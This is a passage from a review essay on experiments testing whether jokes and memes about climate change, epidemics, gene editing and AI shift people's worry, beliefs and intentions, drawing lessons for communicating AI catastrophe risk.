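All these experimenters questioned people right after the message, but the balance between liking a joke and discounting it may shift later. Robin Nabi and colleagues looked for such a shift in 2007, using comedy about social issues rather than the climate. In their first study, 212 undergraduates read monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found him funnier liked him more, followed what he said more closely and argued with it less in their heads, but they also discounted it more.

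In the second study, 204 students read a message adapted from Chris Rock's comedy. The researchers varied how funny it was and told only some of the students that it came from a comedian. The students discounted the funny versions more than the serious ones but thought about them in comparable depth. The funny versions were no more persuasive at first, but a sleeper effect appeared a week later.

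If climate jokes work like this, experimenters who stop after ten minutes will underestimate their effect. But the small gains in certainty after Stewart's and Oliver's clips could also have vanished by the next morning. People who read about AI every day would also hear many other messages that week, some joking and some alarming.

### Whether less worry means less action

The drop in worry after a climate joke would please someone who wants relief, but it might trouble a campaigner. *Youth Perspectives on the Climate Crisis* (Kramer, van de Wetering and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about climate worry, though not about jokes, of 327 people aged 13 to 28 in and around Rotterdam. Those who worried more about the climate felt worse in general, whatever their reasons for acting on it. Worry went with doing more for the climate mainly among people who enjoyed such action or felt guilty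 if they did nothing. People who had made climate action part of their own values did more regardless of how much they worried.

By this account, a joke that reduced worry might lead some supporters who act out of guilt to do less, but would affect few of those who are committed to the cause. An AI safety researcher who thinks the work is important could laugh at a paperclip cartoon with little risk of working less, while someone who signs petitions only after reading a frightening article might not sign after a funny one. The survey can't establish this. It recorded everything at one time, so worry might lead people to act, or people who act might learn more and worry more. It also measured action with a single question about how often people do things that benefit the climate.

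### What the reviews find

Reviewers of many such experiments have found, as Skurka, Eng and Oliver did, that humor affects beliefs more than behavior. Kaltenbacher and Drews (2020), in *An Inconvenient Joke?*, surveyed research on humor in environmental communication from several disciplines. They found generally positive effects on awareness, beliefs and learning, according to Skurka and colleagues. The review doesn't calculate an average effect, so it can't show how large the benefits are. A later review, *Seeing the funny side*, calls the evidence mixed but finds that humor largely succeeds at changing how people think about an environmental problem, which is an early step toward action.

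In a 2018 meta-analysis, Nathan Walter and colleagues averaged the results of studies of humor and persuasion on all kinds of subjects. According to Skurka and colleagues, they found small effects on attitudes and intentions and none on behavior. Parody was the only style of humor that changed attitudes (r = 0.22) or intentions (r = 0.14), and it had a considerably stronger effect on knowledge than on intentions. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in people's intentions. Nobody knows why parody stands out, but researchers may simply have used well-produced parodies with likable performers.

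The result for parody is mildly promising for *Universal Paperclips*, but the comedy in the nature videos was also parody and had no reliable effect on intentions. The meta-analysis also found that humor persuades better when it concerns the subject of the message, particularly among people who care about that subject. This suggests that jokes about AI's actual behavior would work better than opening a talk on AI risk with an unrelated funny story.

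### Climate audiences and AI audiences

In the experiments on climate change, student debt and Brexit, jokes amused people, made them take the message less seriously, and left them less worried and less angry. Because these reactions occurred on all three subjects, they would probably occur with jokes about AI doom too. But their relative strength could easily differ. AI doom is more disputed than climate change and therefore easier to dismiss, so people's discounting of the message could outweigh their amusement and leave them less convinced than before.

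Most Americans had taken sides on climate change before these experiments began. Party is one of the best predictors of their views on it, and a minute of comedy is unlikely to change views tied to party loyalty. Brewer and McKnight suggest that satire could do more where opinions are weaker. Many people presumably have weaker opinions on AI doom than on the climate, so jokes about it may have larger effects than the half point that Stewart and Colbert achieved. But weak opinions can move in either direction. Stewart, Colbert and Oliver all mocked people who deny a danger, whereas much comedy about AI doom mocks people who believe in one, and would reduce perceived risk if it persuaded audiences.

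That opportunity may also be shrinking. In the YouGov polls, American liberals and conservatives have already diverged in their concern about AI ending humanity. If the gap keeps growing, people will more and more interpret AI jokes according to their politics, as Colbert's audience did with his, and experiments on climate humor will become a better guide to AI humor.

The results on intentions are the hardest to apply to AI doom, because people who hear about climate change already know what campaigners want them to do. In the nature-video study, participants rated how likely they were to do 20 specific things, from recycling newspapers to contacting elected officials. No comparable list exists for AI doom. Contacting an official would still make sense, but no household chore makes an AI takeover less likely. In Witte's model, frightened people who can't think of a useful response try to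 get rid of the fear instead. A joke about AI doom may leave its audience without a useful response in mind unless the person telling it also suggests one.

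## Studies of memes as carriers of a warning

A comedian with a minute has time to suggest something useful to do, while a meme gets a few seconds of someone's attention. But memes have their own advantages. Anyone can put new words on a familiar picture and send it to friends, who may see a dozen more on the same subject that week. The joke comes from somebody they know, and on public platforms strangers comment underneath it. Experiments that show people a couple of memes on a survey page capture the picture and the words, but very little of this repetition and social context.

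### Making, sharing and commenting

People who make a meme have to think about its subject for longer than people who scroll past it, so they may be the ones it affects most. In *Fridays for Future and Mondays for Memes*, Johann, Höhnle and Dombrowski (2023) surveyed 325 people who made and shared memes about Fridays for Future, the climate protest movement that Greta Thunberg started. Those who made and shared more memes cared more about the issue and discussed it with more people online, and both were associated with more political participation. They conclude that memes help to mobilize people. But they surveyed people only once, in the spring of 2021, so the link may instead arise because committed activists make more memes. If Johann and colleagues are right, campaigners about AI would gain more by giving people blank templates to fill in than by giving them finished memes.

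Other people's comments also affect how people respond to a meme. Kovacheva, Wiener and colleagues (2022), in *Online Engagement with Memes and Comments about Climate Change*, showed Americans a meme that called climate change either real or a scam, followed by four comments that all supported or all opposed it. In the first of three experiments, with 255 people, those who agreed with the meme rated their willingness to "like" it at 4.42 out of 7 when the comments were supportive and 3.84 when they were hostile. The difference was only borderline significant, but the later experiments found the same pattern. A worried reader might likewise hesitate to "like" a meme about AI doom if all the comments mock it.

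People who already agreed with the meme were more willing to share it (averaging 3.24) than those who didn't (1.54), and the comments made hardly any difference. This is a problem for using memes to spread a warning, because the people most willing to share a meme already accept its message, and many of their friends probably do too.

### Readier to act, but no more afraid

Zhang and Pinto (2021), in *Changing the World One Meme at a Time*, tested whether climate memes affect perceived risk and willingness to take part in online climate campaigns. People who saw the memes were more willing to take part but didn't see climate change as any riskier. Empathy statistically accounted for the increase. Climate memes often show what animals and people stand to suffer, and feeling for them seems to have made viewers more willing to take part.

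The comedy over nature footage had the opposite effect, slightly raising perceived risk but not intentions. One reason may be that Zhang and Pinto asked about online engagement, which can take just a tap, whereas the nature study also asked about actions such as contacting officials. People may also be moved to act on a danger without changing their estimate of it. If so, memes would be better at motivating people who already accept the warning than at convincing anyone new.

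It would be harder for memes about AI doom to work by evoking empathy. A climate meme can show a hungry polar bear, but the stock characters of AI memes, such as the shoggoth and the robot overlord, represent the threat rather than its victims. The victims would be everyone at some future date, and it is difficult to draw a group that large that hasn't been harmed yet.

### Memes before a Swiss vote

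*Can political internet memes influence information selection of young adults?* (Zerback, Johann and Haas, 2026) reports an online experiment with 584 Swiss people aged 18 to 30. It took place about two weeks before the Swiss vote of February 13, 2022, on banning tobacco advertisements that reach children and on changing a tax companies pay when they raise capital. Everyone read a short neutral description of the vote. Some then saw two memes about one of the issues, others saw two memes with the same pictures but jokes about cats or YouTube ads, and the rest saw none.

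One of the pictures was the popular photograph of a man turning to stare at a passing woman while his girlfriend looks on in disgust. In the tobacco version, the man represents the Swiss Confederation, the girlfriend represents the protection of young people, and the other woman represents tobacco advertising. Anyone who knows the photograph can immediately grasp an accusation that would take a paragraph to make in a speech.

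Seeing political memes raised interest in the issue by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and its perceived importance by 0.27, compared with seeing no memes. The memes about cats and ads also raised interest, by 0.22 points, but this effect was only just reliable. Some of the political memes' effect may therefore have come from putting people in a good mood.

The participants then chose which of four articles they would like to read. Two were about the votes, one was about the dry winter and one was about the Winter Olympics. They could also decline all four, and 16 percent did. Seeing a political meme made no difference to whether people picked the article on the issue it joked about. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a joke will lead people to the argument behind it, although choosing a headline in a survey isn't quite the same as clicking on one.

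Zerback and colleagues suggest that two memes may have been too few, and suspect that some people were put off because they didn't get the joke. People who had seen political memes rated their ability to explain them at 3.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.79 for those who had seen the other memes. People who understood the political memes were more interested in the issue, but they may have understood the memes because they were already interested. Jokes from inside the AI industry, such as the shoggoth, are probably even harder to understand.

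Making AI doom seem more important could still help people who warn about it, since many of their listeners seldom think about it. But the Swiss participants knew that a ballot was coming up within two weeks. Most people who see an AI meme have no set date for acting on their interest, and it may fade before they get a chance to.

### Science videos on TikTok

Bunquin's (2025) University of Oregon dissertation, *Funny, Felt, Familiar*, begins with a study of what draws attention to science on TikTok. The sample was 1,025 videos that 114 popular science creators posted between January and early October 2024. About 22 percent used humor. After controlling for creator, subject and length, Bunquin found that funny videos got about 27 percent more likes a day than others, 30 percent more shares and 21 percent more comments, but not reliably more views.

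Videos that imitated a familiar TikTok format, such as "get ready with me", got about 51 percent more views. Those that borrowed film clips or referred to pop culture got about 35 percent fewer, perhaps because many viewers missed the reference. These figures compare videos that creators chose to make, and creators may save their jokes for subjects that people like anyway. Even so, the figures suggest that joking does more to get a reaction from people who are already watching than to bring in new viewers.

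Bunquin then tested what memes do to a viewer's opinions, in an experiment with 610 Americans aged 18 to 25. Each watched one of three versions of a video of just under a minute, in which an allergist explains penicillin allergies. The words were the same in all three. One version had stock footage and a voice-over, the second put the doctor on screen in front of the footage, and the third added trending music, sound effects, hashtags and reaction clips. The average ratings were:

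| | Voice-over | Doctor on screen | Memes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirth (1–5) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Feelings, from negative to positive (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Doctor's warmth (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Doctor's competence (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Perceived risk (1–5) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The memes made the video funnier but slightly less pleasant to watch. They barely changed trust in the doctor or perceived risk, so they didn't noticeably weaken or strengthen the message.

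Bunquin goes further and concludes from a statistical model that memes lowered perceived risk by being funny. The model's figures don't support this. Memes raised mirth (0.57), and people who felt more mirth saw more risk (0.12). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about +0.07, but the dissertation reports −0.04. The averages in the table are a safer guide because they don't depend on the model.

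Few of the participants knew or cared much about penicillin allergies beforehand, and no political party has a position on them. AI doom looks similar to someone hearing of it for the first time. But a qualified doctor explained the facts throughout, and the memes only accompanied the explanation. Most memes about AI doom come without an expert, so any warning has to be in the joke itself.

### Memes that cast doubt on a warning

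People who think a warning is nonsense can use memes too. In *Cognitive and Emotional Impact of Politically-polarized Internet Memes About Climate Change*, Wong, Priniski and Holyoak (2022) showed 493 Americans five memes each, which were either conservative memes about the climate, liberal memes about the climate or memes on neutral subjects. Everyone then read a passage from NASA's website about rising carbon dioxide, with a graph, and rated from 1 to 4 how objective and believable it was and how much they trusted it and NASA.

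Conservatives who had seen conservative memes rated the passage 0.32 points lower on average than conservatives who had seen liberal memes (d = 0.53). Liberals showed a smaller gap in the same direction, at 0.18 points (d = 0.30). Seeing five memes apparently shifted how people judged scientific evidence, even when the memes contradicted their politics. Because the comparison is between two opposing sets of memes, it doesn't show how much of the gap came from conservative memes lowering trust and how much from liberal memes raising it.

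Someone who has just seen five memes portraying AI doomers as hysterical might likewise find the next safety report less credible, whatever its quality.

### What climate memes contain

Sorting memes by content can show what warning, if any, people are passing on. *Humour Styles in Climate Change Memes on Reddit* (Bruns, 2025) summarizes a conference talk by Nadezhda Ozornina on 787 memes from r/ClimateMemes, a Reddit forum whose users are mostly climate activists. More of the memes were about the consequences of climate change, especially extreme heat, than about its causes or what to do about it. When they mentioned a measure, it was typically a switch to renewable energy. Much of the humor was aggressive, and the memes mostly blamed humanity as a whole, politics, older generations or the rich.

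Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance*, collected 1,184 climate memes from 47 Reddit forums, about half of them from r/ClimateMemes. They judged that 78 percent of the memes came from people convinced that climate change is real and 17 percent from skeptics. Of the memes from the convinced group, 42 percent addressed whether enough is being done, 40 percent showed harmful consequences and 37 percent blamed human activity, though a meme could count in several categories. Of the skeptics' memes, 78 percent cast doubt on whether the public is hearing the truth about the danger.

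In a subset of 235 memes, Zhou and colleagues classed only 13 as being about what action could achieve, and that category also covers memes that present catastrophe as inevitable. Complaints that governments do too little are common, but they don't give readers anything to do. Neither Bruns nor Zhou and colleagues report what share of memes include a step the reader could take.

Under Witte's model, a warning should pair the threat with a useful response, and many climate memes are poor warnings by that standard. Memes about AI doom may well be worse, because almost the only response they include is saying "please" to a chatbot.

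A count of this kind can't show how readers take a meme. More than a third of the skeptical memes in the collection came from r/TheRightCantMeme, whose name suggests that its members post such memes to mock them. People can use the same picture to deny climate change in one forum and to ridicule deniers in another. Likewise, a frightened AI researcher can make a meme in earnest, and others can repost it to mock people who share that fear.

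The number of memes peaked in September 2019, around Thunberg's speech at the United Nations, and again in December, around that year's international climate talks, so meme makers seem to have been following the news.

### Reach and effect

The changes in these experiments were small or absent, but a small change can add up if enough people see the joke. In a hypothetical example, two million people see a meme about AI doom, which raises their perceived risk by an average of 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. Another 50,000 people watch a serious documentary, which raises theirs by an average of 0.5 points. Multiplying viewers by average change gives 40,000 points for the meme and 25,000 for the documentary, so the meme has the larger total effect.

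Whether the meme or the documentary works better can depend on the result campaigners want. Suppose the meme leads one viewer in 100,000 to write to a politician, and the documentary leads one in 500. The meme then produces 20 letters from 2 million viewers, and the documentary produces 100 from 50,000. Campaigners who need letters would do better with the documentary, because a slight change in what millions of people believe may never lead anyone to act.

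Wide reach also multiplies any harm a meme does. If the meme lowered perceived risk by 0.02 points because viewers took the whole subject for a joke, it would more than cancel the documentary's gains.

None of the experiments on memes could have detected a change that small. If people's answers have a standard deviation of one point, a comparison of two equal groups would need nearly 80,000 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 points. Bunquin's study had 610 participants. When a study of that size finds no change in perceived risk, it rules out a large effect on each viewer, but not a tiny one that would matter across millions of people.

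Reach is also hard to predict from an average. The videos in Bunquin's TikTok sample averaged about 262,000 views, but half of them had 32,000 or fewer, and one had 27 million. A single funny video by someone else would probably get closer to 32,000, and perhaps fewer, since the creators in the sample already had large followings.

To make the calculation for AI memes, researchers would need to know how many different people saw each one and how many of those weren't already worried. They would need the average change, up or down, in perceived risk, intention or behavior, compared with similar people who didn't see the meme. They would also need to know how much of the change remained after a month, and whether a tenth meme adds anything to the effect of the first nine. AI campaigners can supply view counts, but these include repeat views and don't separate newcomers from existing fans.

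## Experiments with jokes about emergencies, gene editing and AI

In May 2011 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US government's public health agency, published a joking blog post on how to prepare for a zombie apocalypse. Millions of people viewed it, and two researchers later tested whether it made readers more willing to prepare for an emergency. Emergencies such as floods and epidemics are closer to most people's lives than AI doom, and everyone can do something about them, so if a joke about one doesn't lead to action, the reason isn't a lack of useful steps.

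### Zombies and emergency kits

The CDC's premise was that anyone ready for zombies is also ready for a pandemic, a hurricane or a flood. The post told readers to put together an emergency kit, make a plan and look up more information. According to the National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015), it got more than 2.3 million page views within a week. The blog had been averaging 80 an hour, or about 13,000 a week. The campaign's manager said it aimed to raise awareness among people the agency didn't usually reach, and by that standard it succeeded.

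Fraustino and Ma (2015), in *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign*, randomly assigned university students to read either the CDC's zombie post or the same post with natural disasters in place of the zombies. They also varied whether it appeared as social media or traditional media. Students who read about zombies reported weaker intentions to get an emergency kit, make a plan, be prepared or look for more information.

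The National Communication Association article, which the researchers wrote themselves, suggests that the campaign may have reduced some young adults' intentions to prepare. The experiment can't show this, because every student read one of the posts. Without a group that read neither, we can't tell whether the zombie post reduced students' intentions to prepare or just raised them less than the hurricane post did. The difference matters because the zombie post got more than 170 times the usual traffic, which would have multiplied even a small benefit or harm.

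The experiment also didn't test the post's main advantage, its ability to attract readers, because the students had to read whatever they were given. Many people who opened the post because it was about zombies would never have opened one about flood preparation.

Replacing the zombies changed the danger as well as the tone. A student who reads about hurricanes has a reason to buy bottled water, while a student who reads about zombies has to remember that the advice is about something else. Some may have dismissed the message as a joke, and others may have taken it seriously but not thought of a flood. Jokes about AI overlords have the same weakness, because listeners have to replace the overlord with a danger they might believe in.

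### A funny speech during an epidemic

The students read about zombies when they weren't facing a disaster, but in the spring of 2020 some Italian mayors joked about a danger that was already killing people. The mayor of Reggio Calabria told a jogger breaking the lockdown that he wasn't Will Smith in *I Am Legend*, a film about the last man in New York. The mayor of Lucera scolded residents for having hairdressers visit them at home, reminded them that coffins are closed, and asked, "Who will see all these beautiful hairstyles in the coffins?"

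Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Using Humor to Promote Social Distancing on Tiktok During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tested similar speech in China from January 30 to February 2, 2020, early in the epidemic. Participants in an online panel saw a news report about a fictional village of 600 people. Some were told that the village had found no new cases the day before, and others that it had 49 more cases than the previous day. Everyone then heard the village's party secretary tell residents over a loudspeaker to stay at home. In the funny version, he insulted people who went out and gathered in groups, and in the serious version, he gave facts.

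The average ratings below are on seven-point scales, with the funny speech first. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two speeches had the same effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| | No new cases | 49 more cases |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to like, share or comment | 5.05 and 4.37 (p = 0.03) | No reliable difference (p = 0.12) |
| Willingness to follow the rules | No reliable difference (p = 0.50) | 5.57 and 6.18 (p = 0.08) |
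| Perceived risk | No reliable difference (p = 0.61) | 4.65 and 5.90 (p < 0.001) |
| Liking for the speaker | 5.67 and 4.81 (p < 0.01) | No reliable difference (p = 0.93) |

When the village had no new cases, the jokes made people like the speaker more and made them more willing to share the video. When there were many new cases, the jokes lowered perceived risk by 1.25 points, or about 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual convention.

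The effects on following the rules are much less certain. Xiao and Yu write in their summary that humor increased people's intentions to follow the rules when the danger was low, but their results show no reliable difference. With 49 more cases, people who heard the jokes were 0.61 points less willing to comply, a moderate drop that falls short of the usual standard of evidence.

The overall averages imply that people in the no-cases groups rated the risk at roughly 5, whichever speech they heard. The bad news therefore seems to have raised perceived risk only when a serious speech followed it. If so, the jokes stopped the news from alarming people but didn't make them feel safer than they would have without the news.

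These results come from 139 people, about 35 in each group, after the researchers excluded another 61 who failed attention checks. Xiao and Yu suggest treating the experiment as a pilot. The two speeches also differed in more than humor. Listeners rated the serious one as far more rational (4.81 against 3.12), so they may have judged the risk lower after the funny speech because it gave them fewer facts. Others may have resented the insults. Many jokes about AI doom also leave out the facts, but most don't insult the listener.

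### The wider record on health

*Humor in Social Media Health Communication* (Hu, Ngai and Koon, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of funny health messages from professionals, organizations and researchers. Nineteen of the studies examined engagement, mostly likes, shares, comments and views, and 18 of those found that funny messages got more of it. The other study found that funny videos about depression and anxiety got fewer likes. The zombie post's popularity and the greater willingness to share the village video fit these findings.

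There is much less evidence that funny messages change what people do about their health. Hu and colleagues count only two studies in which humor directly affected what people intended to do. Humor made people more willing to look for health information in one and to buy healthy food in the other, but neither study shows that anyone acted. None of the 32 studies followed people over time, so none could have detected the sleeper effect that Nabi and colleagues found after a week.

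The review also concludes that humor works better when a crisis is less severe. The village experiment is part of the evidence for this, so the review doesn't independently confirm that experiment. Hu and colleagues also say the funny speech made people in the village without cases more willing to follow the rules. Xiao and Yu's summary makes the same claim, but their results don't show it.

Another study in the review gives better evidence for the drop in perceived risk. It compared funny and frightening CDC tweets about social distancing. The funny ones aroused less fear and guilt, and people who felt less of these emotions thought COVID was less serious and that they were less likely to catch it. But the study compared the funny tweets only with frightening ones, so they may have left people about as worried as a plain announcement would have.

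In an experiment with funny anti-smoking videos on Facebook, people who saw the videos among comments about health thought smoking was riskier and had stronger intentions to avoid it, so humor doesn't always make a danger seem smaller. Viewers may have used the comments to judge which part of the joke to take seriously. A meme about AI doom could likewise affect people differently in a thread about safety research than in a thread of robot jokes.

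Mocking comments can also weaken a serious warning. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment with 681 people on "Say No to Raw Dough", a CDC campaign against eating uncooked cookie dough. Everyone saw the campaign's posts, followed by other users' posts that either mocked it or took it seriously. People who saw the mockery thought others considered it unimportant to avoid raw dough, and this belief was associated with weaker intentions to follow the advice.

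The cookie dough result suggests that jokes about AI doom could do harm without changing anyone's view of the technology. Someone who hears three friends make the overlord joke may still think the danger is real, but conclude that nobody else does and that it would be odd to act on it. Obrdlik expected shared jokes to have the opposite effect, by showing people that they weren't alone in their fear. The effect probably depends on whether listeners think the joke is about the danger or about the people who worry about it.

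Hu and colleagues' review excluded studies of jokes that ordinary people make for fun or to comment on events. Most memes about AI doom are jokes of this kind, so the findings apply more directly to campaign groups such as ControlAI, which plan their messages and can pair a joke with a next step. In one focus group study in the review, social media users said they preferred funny posts that let them swipe through to more information.

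### When people disagree about how near the danger is

Everyone in the village experiment learned how many cases there were. AI doom has no such count, and people who follow the subject closely disagree about it, so the same meme may reach people who see the danger differently. For someone who accepts Christiano's forecast of a possible takeover within three years, the present is like the village with 49 more cases, while for someone who agrees with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, it is more like the village with none.

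If AI jokes worked as the funny speech did, people who think the danger is remote would like and share them without becoming more worried, and people who think it is close would become less worried. Campaigners who used such jokes would spread their warning widely but persuade few people of it.

The result might not hold as well for fear of an AI takeover. According to benign violation theory, people who think a takeover is close may not find the joke funny, so it wouldn't calm them. The participants had also learned about the village only moments before they heard the speech. Someone who has worried about AI for ten years has a firmer opinion, and a similar joke is unlikely to lower their concern by more than a point.

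Xiao and Yu cite a study of rumors, which may be closer to the situation with AI because it concerns a crisis that may or may not be real. A humorous response made the crisis seem less severe while the rumor was unconfirmed, but made the spokesperson seem less sincere once it was confirmed. Amazon responded to an unconfirmed fear with humor in its Chris Hemsworth commercial, which might reassure viewers now but look very bad after a serious accident with a home assistant.

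Xiao and Yu recommend using humor before an outbreak and during the recovery, and plain facts while cases are rising. AI doom wouldn't include a recovery, so their advice would limit humor to the period before the crisis. Campaigners could joke while most people think the danger is distant, then become serious once AI systems start to do visible harm. But they would have to agree on when that point had come, and some think it already has.

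### Gene editing on *Last Week Tonight*

Gene editing, like AI, is new, hard to understand, and both promising and frightening. Its best-known tool, CRISPR, lets scientists change DNA fairly easily. In a 2018 segment of *Last Week Tonight*, John Oliver covered gene editing's possible cures and ethical dangers.

In *CRISPR is easy*, Eichmeier and Xenos (2024) used the episode to test whether comedy can get uninterested people to pay attention to a scientific issue and learn about it. In May 2020 they randomly assigned 303 Americans to watch about four minutes of Oliver, a serious *60 Minutes* news report, or the chef Ina Garten making a coconut cake. Oliver's clip and the news report contained the same three facts about CRISPR. Viewers then chose one of three articles to read, rated how well informed they were about gene editing, and answered a question on each fact.

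| | *Last Week Tonight* | *60 Minutes* | Coconut cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the article on gene editing | 52% | 55% | 49% |
| Knew that CRISPR makes changing DNA easy | 84% | 90% | 72% |
| Knew that it could help cure diseases | 94% | 93% | 68% |
| Knew that it wasn't ready for wide use | 79% | 84% | 66% |
| How well informed they felt (1–5) | 2.30 | 2.41 | 1.89 |

People who watched Oliver were no more likely to choose the article on gene editing than those who watched the cake video, whatever their interest in science. The Swiss political memes also did not change what people chose to read.

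The evidence on learning is more favorable to comedy, though the serious report had a similar result. Eichmeier and Xenos expected the least interested viewers to learn the most, but found some sign of this on only one question, whether CRISPR makes changing DNA easy. They estimated that people with low interest in science had an 89 percent chance of answering correctly after the cake video and a 95 percent chance after Oliver's segment, but this difference was not statistically significant in a follow-up test. The serious report was associated with nearly the same improvement in this group, from 88 to 95 percent.

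These estimates leave out everyone who answered "don't know", so they miss viewers who went from having no idea to knowing the answer. The simple percentages in the table include those viewers. They suggest that Oliver's clip taught people something about all three facts, but that the news report taught at least as much about two of them and roughly the same amount about the third, so the jokes neither helped people learn nor hindered them much.

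Oliver's viewers learned some facts and rated themselves about 0.4 points better informed than the cake group. People who watched the news report gained slightly more confidence than Oliver's viewers. Critics of political comedy worry that it makes viewers feel informed without teaching them anything, but a false sense of knowledge may be a risk of short videos in general.

Overconfidence after watching a funny clip could be a bigger problem with AI doom than with gene editing, because the important questions about AI doom don't have agreed answers. A viewer can learn in four minutes that CRISPR isn't ready for wide use. A funny clip of the same length could teach viewers what the paperclip maximizer is and leave them thinking they know whether AI is dangerous.

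The experiment was a poor test of people who don't care about science, because few of them took part. Seventy-three percent of the participants rated their interest 2 or 3 out of 3, perhaps because the pandemic had kept science in the news every day. Oliver's clip also included a comparison, from the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, of gene editing to cutting and pasting in a word processor. The comparison is a clear explanation rather than a joke, so if it helped viewers understand the first fact, a serious program could have used it just as well.

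### A scientist's cartoon about AI

Yeo, Su and colleagues tested jokes about AI in a large experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of Humor on Three Scientific Issues*. In September and October 2020, they showed Americans a made-up Twitter conversation that began with a cartoon posted by a fictional scientist, Dr. Jamie Devon. The subject was AI for 2,212 participants, and either global warming or the microbes that live in and on the body for the others.

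The AI cartoon was about self-driving cars, and two invented users commented on the loss of jobs. It came in four versions. One gave a machine human qualities, one used mild satire, one did both, and one presented the same information without a joke. The three joke versions carried the hashtag "#funny".

People found the versions with jokes only slightly funnier than the plain version, which they rated at about 4.3 for amusement on a seven-point scale, above the midpoint. Giving the machine human qualities and using satire each added about 0.3 points, and combining them added about 0.5. The differences between versions accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in people's amusement.

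Yeo and colleagues found that people who were more amused were also more willing to like, retweet or share the post, by about 0.6 points for each point of amusement. This link was stronger among people who generally seek out humor. More amused people also found Devon more likable (0.48 points for each point of amusement) and were readier to accept the conversation as an appropriate and legitimate source of science information (0.46 points).

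People who already like scientists may find their posts funnier. As with people's moods in Myrick's meme experiment, the researchers didn't assign amusement at random, so the figures don't support the conclusion that scientists should joke about AI to be liked and trusted.

Overall, people who saw a joke don't seem to have liked Devon more than people who saw the plain version. The satirical cartoon raised amusement by 0.32 points, and each point of amusement went with 0.48 points more liking, which gives a gain of about 0.15 points. But among people who were equally amused, those who had seen the satire liked Devon 0.19 points less than those who had seen the plain version. Together, these give a change of about −0.04 points, which is practically zero. The same calculation gives similar results for the other two jokes. For legitimacy, all three totals are slightly negative, between −0.05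 and −0.17 points.

Opposite effects seem to have canceled out, as they did in Droog and Burgers's experiments with satirical news. Joking took away some seriousness, and a joke made up for that only if it amused people. A very funny scientist might therefore gain from joking about AI, while an average one would do no better than with a plain post.

These results reveal little about AI doom. Self-driving cars can kill people, but nobody expects them to end humanity. The reported results cover amusement, sharing, and opinions of the scientist and the post, but not worry, perceived risk or support for any policy. The participants also answered two years before ChatGPT came out, when AI was less familiar to them than global warming. A joke that seemed harmless in 2020 might strike people differently now that they use AI every day and hear warnings about it in the news.

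### Experiments on AI catastrophe without jokes

Searches of research databases turn up no experiment in which people see a joke about AI catastrophe and then report how worried they are or how likely they think such a catastrophe is. An unpublished one may exist. The most similar published studies use serious messages rather than jokes.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi gave people five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, the headlines were about existential risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

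The same method could test jokes. Researchers could have a comedian rewrite the headlines about existential risk for a new group, keeping the facts the same. Comparing this group with the readers of the serious headlines would show what the humor changed, and comparing it with the control group would show whether the jokes were better or worse than saying nothing. The zombie experiment lacked the second comparison. The researchers would also need to check beforehand that people found the jokes funnier than the originals by more than a fraction of a point.

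A serious talk can apparently change people's estimates of AI risk a good deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, which was followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterward. The change was larger among people who had known less about the subject.

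That shift is much bigger than the small changes in belief after most of the funny climate videos, but the two aren't comparable. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend and heard a whole event rather than a minute of comedy, and there was no comparison audience that heard something else. A comedian could test what humor adds by presenting the same arguments to another group, preferably people new to the subject, since those who already knew it well changed their estimates least.
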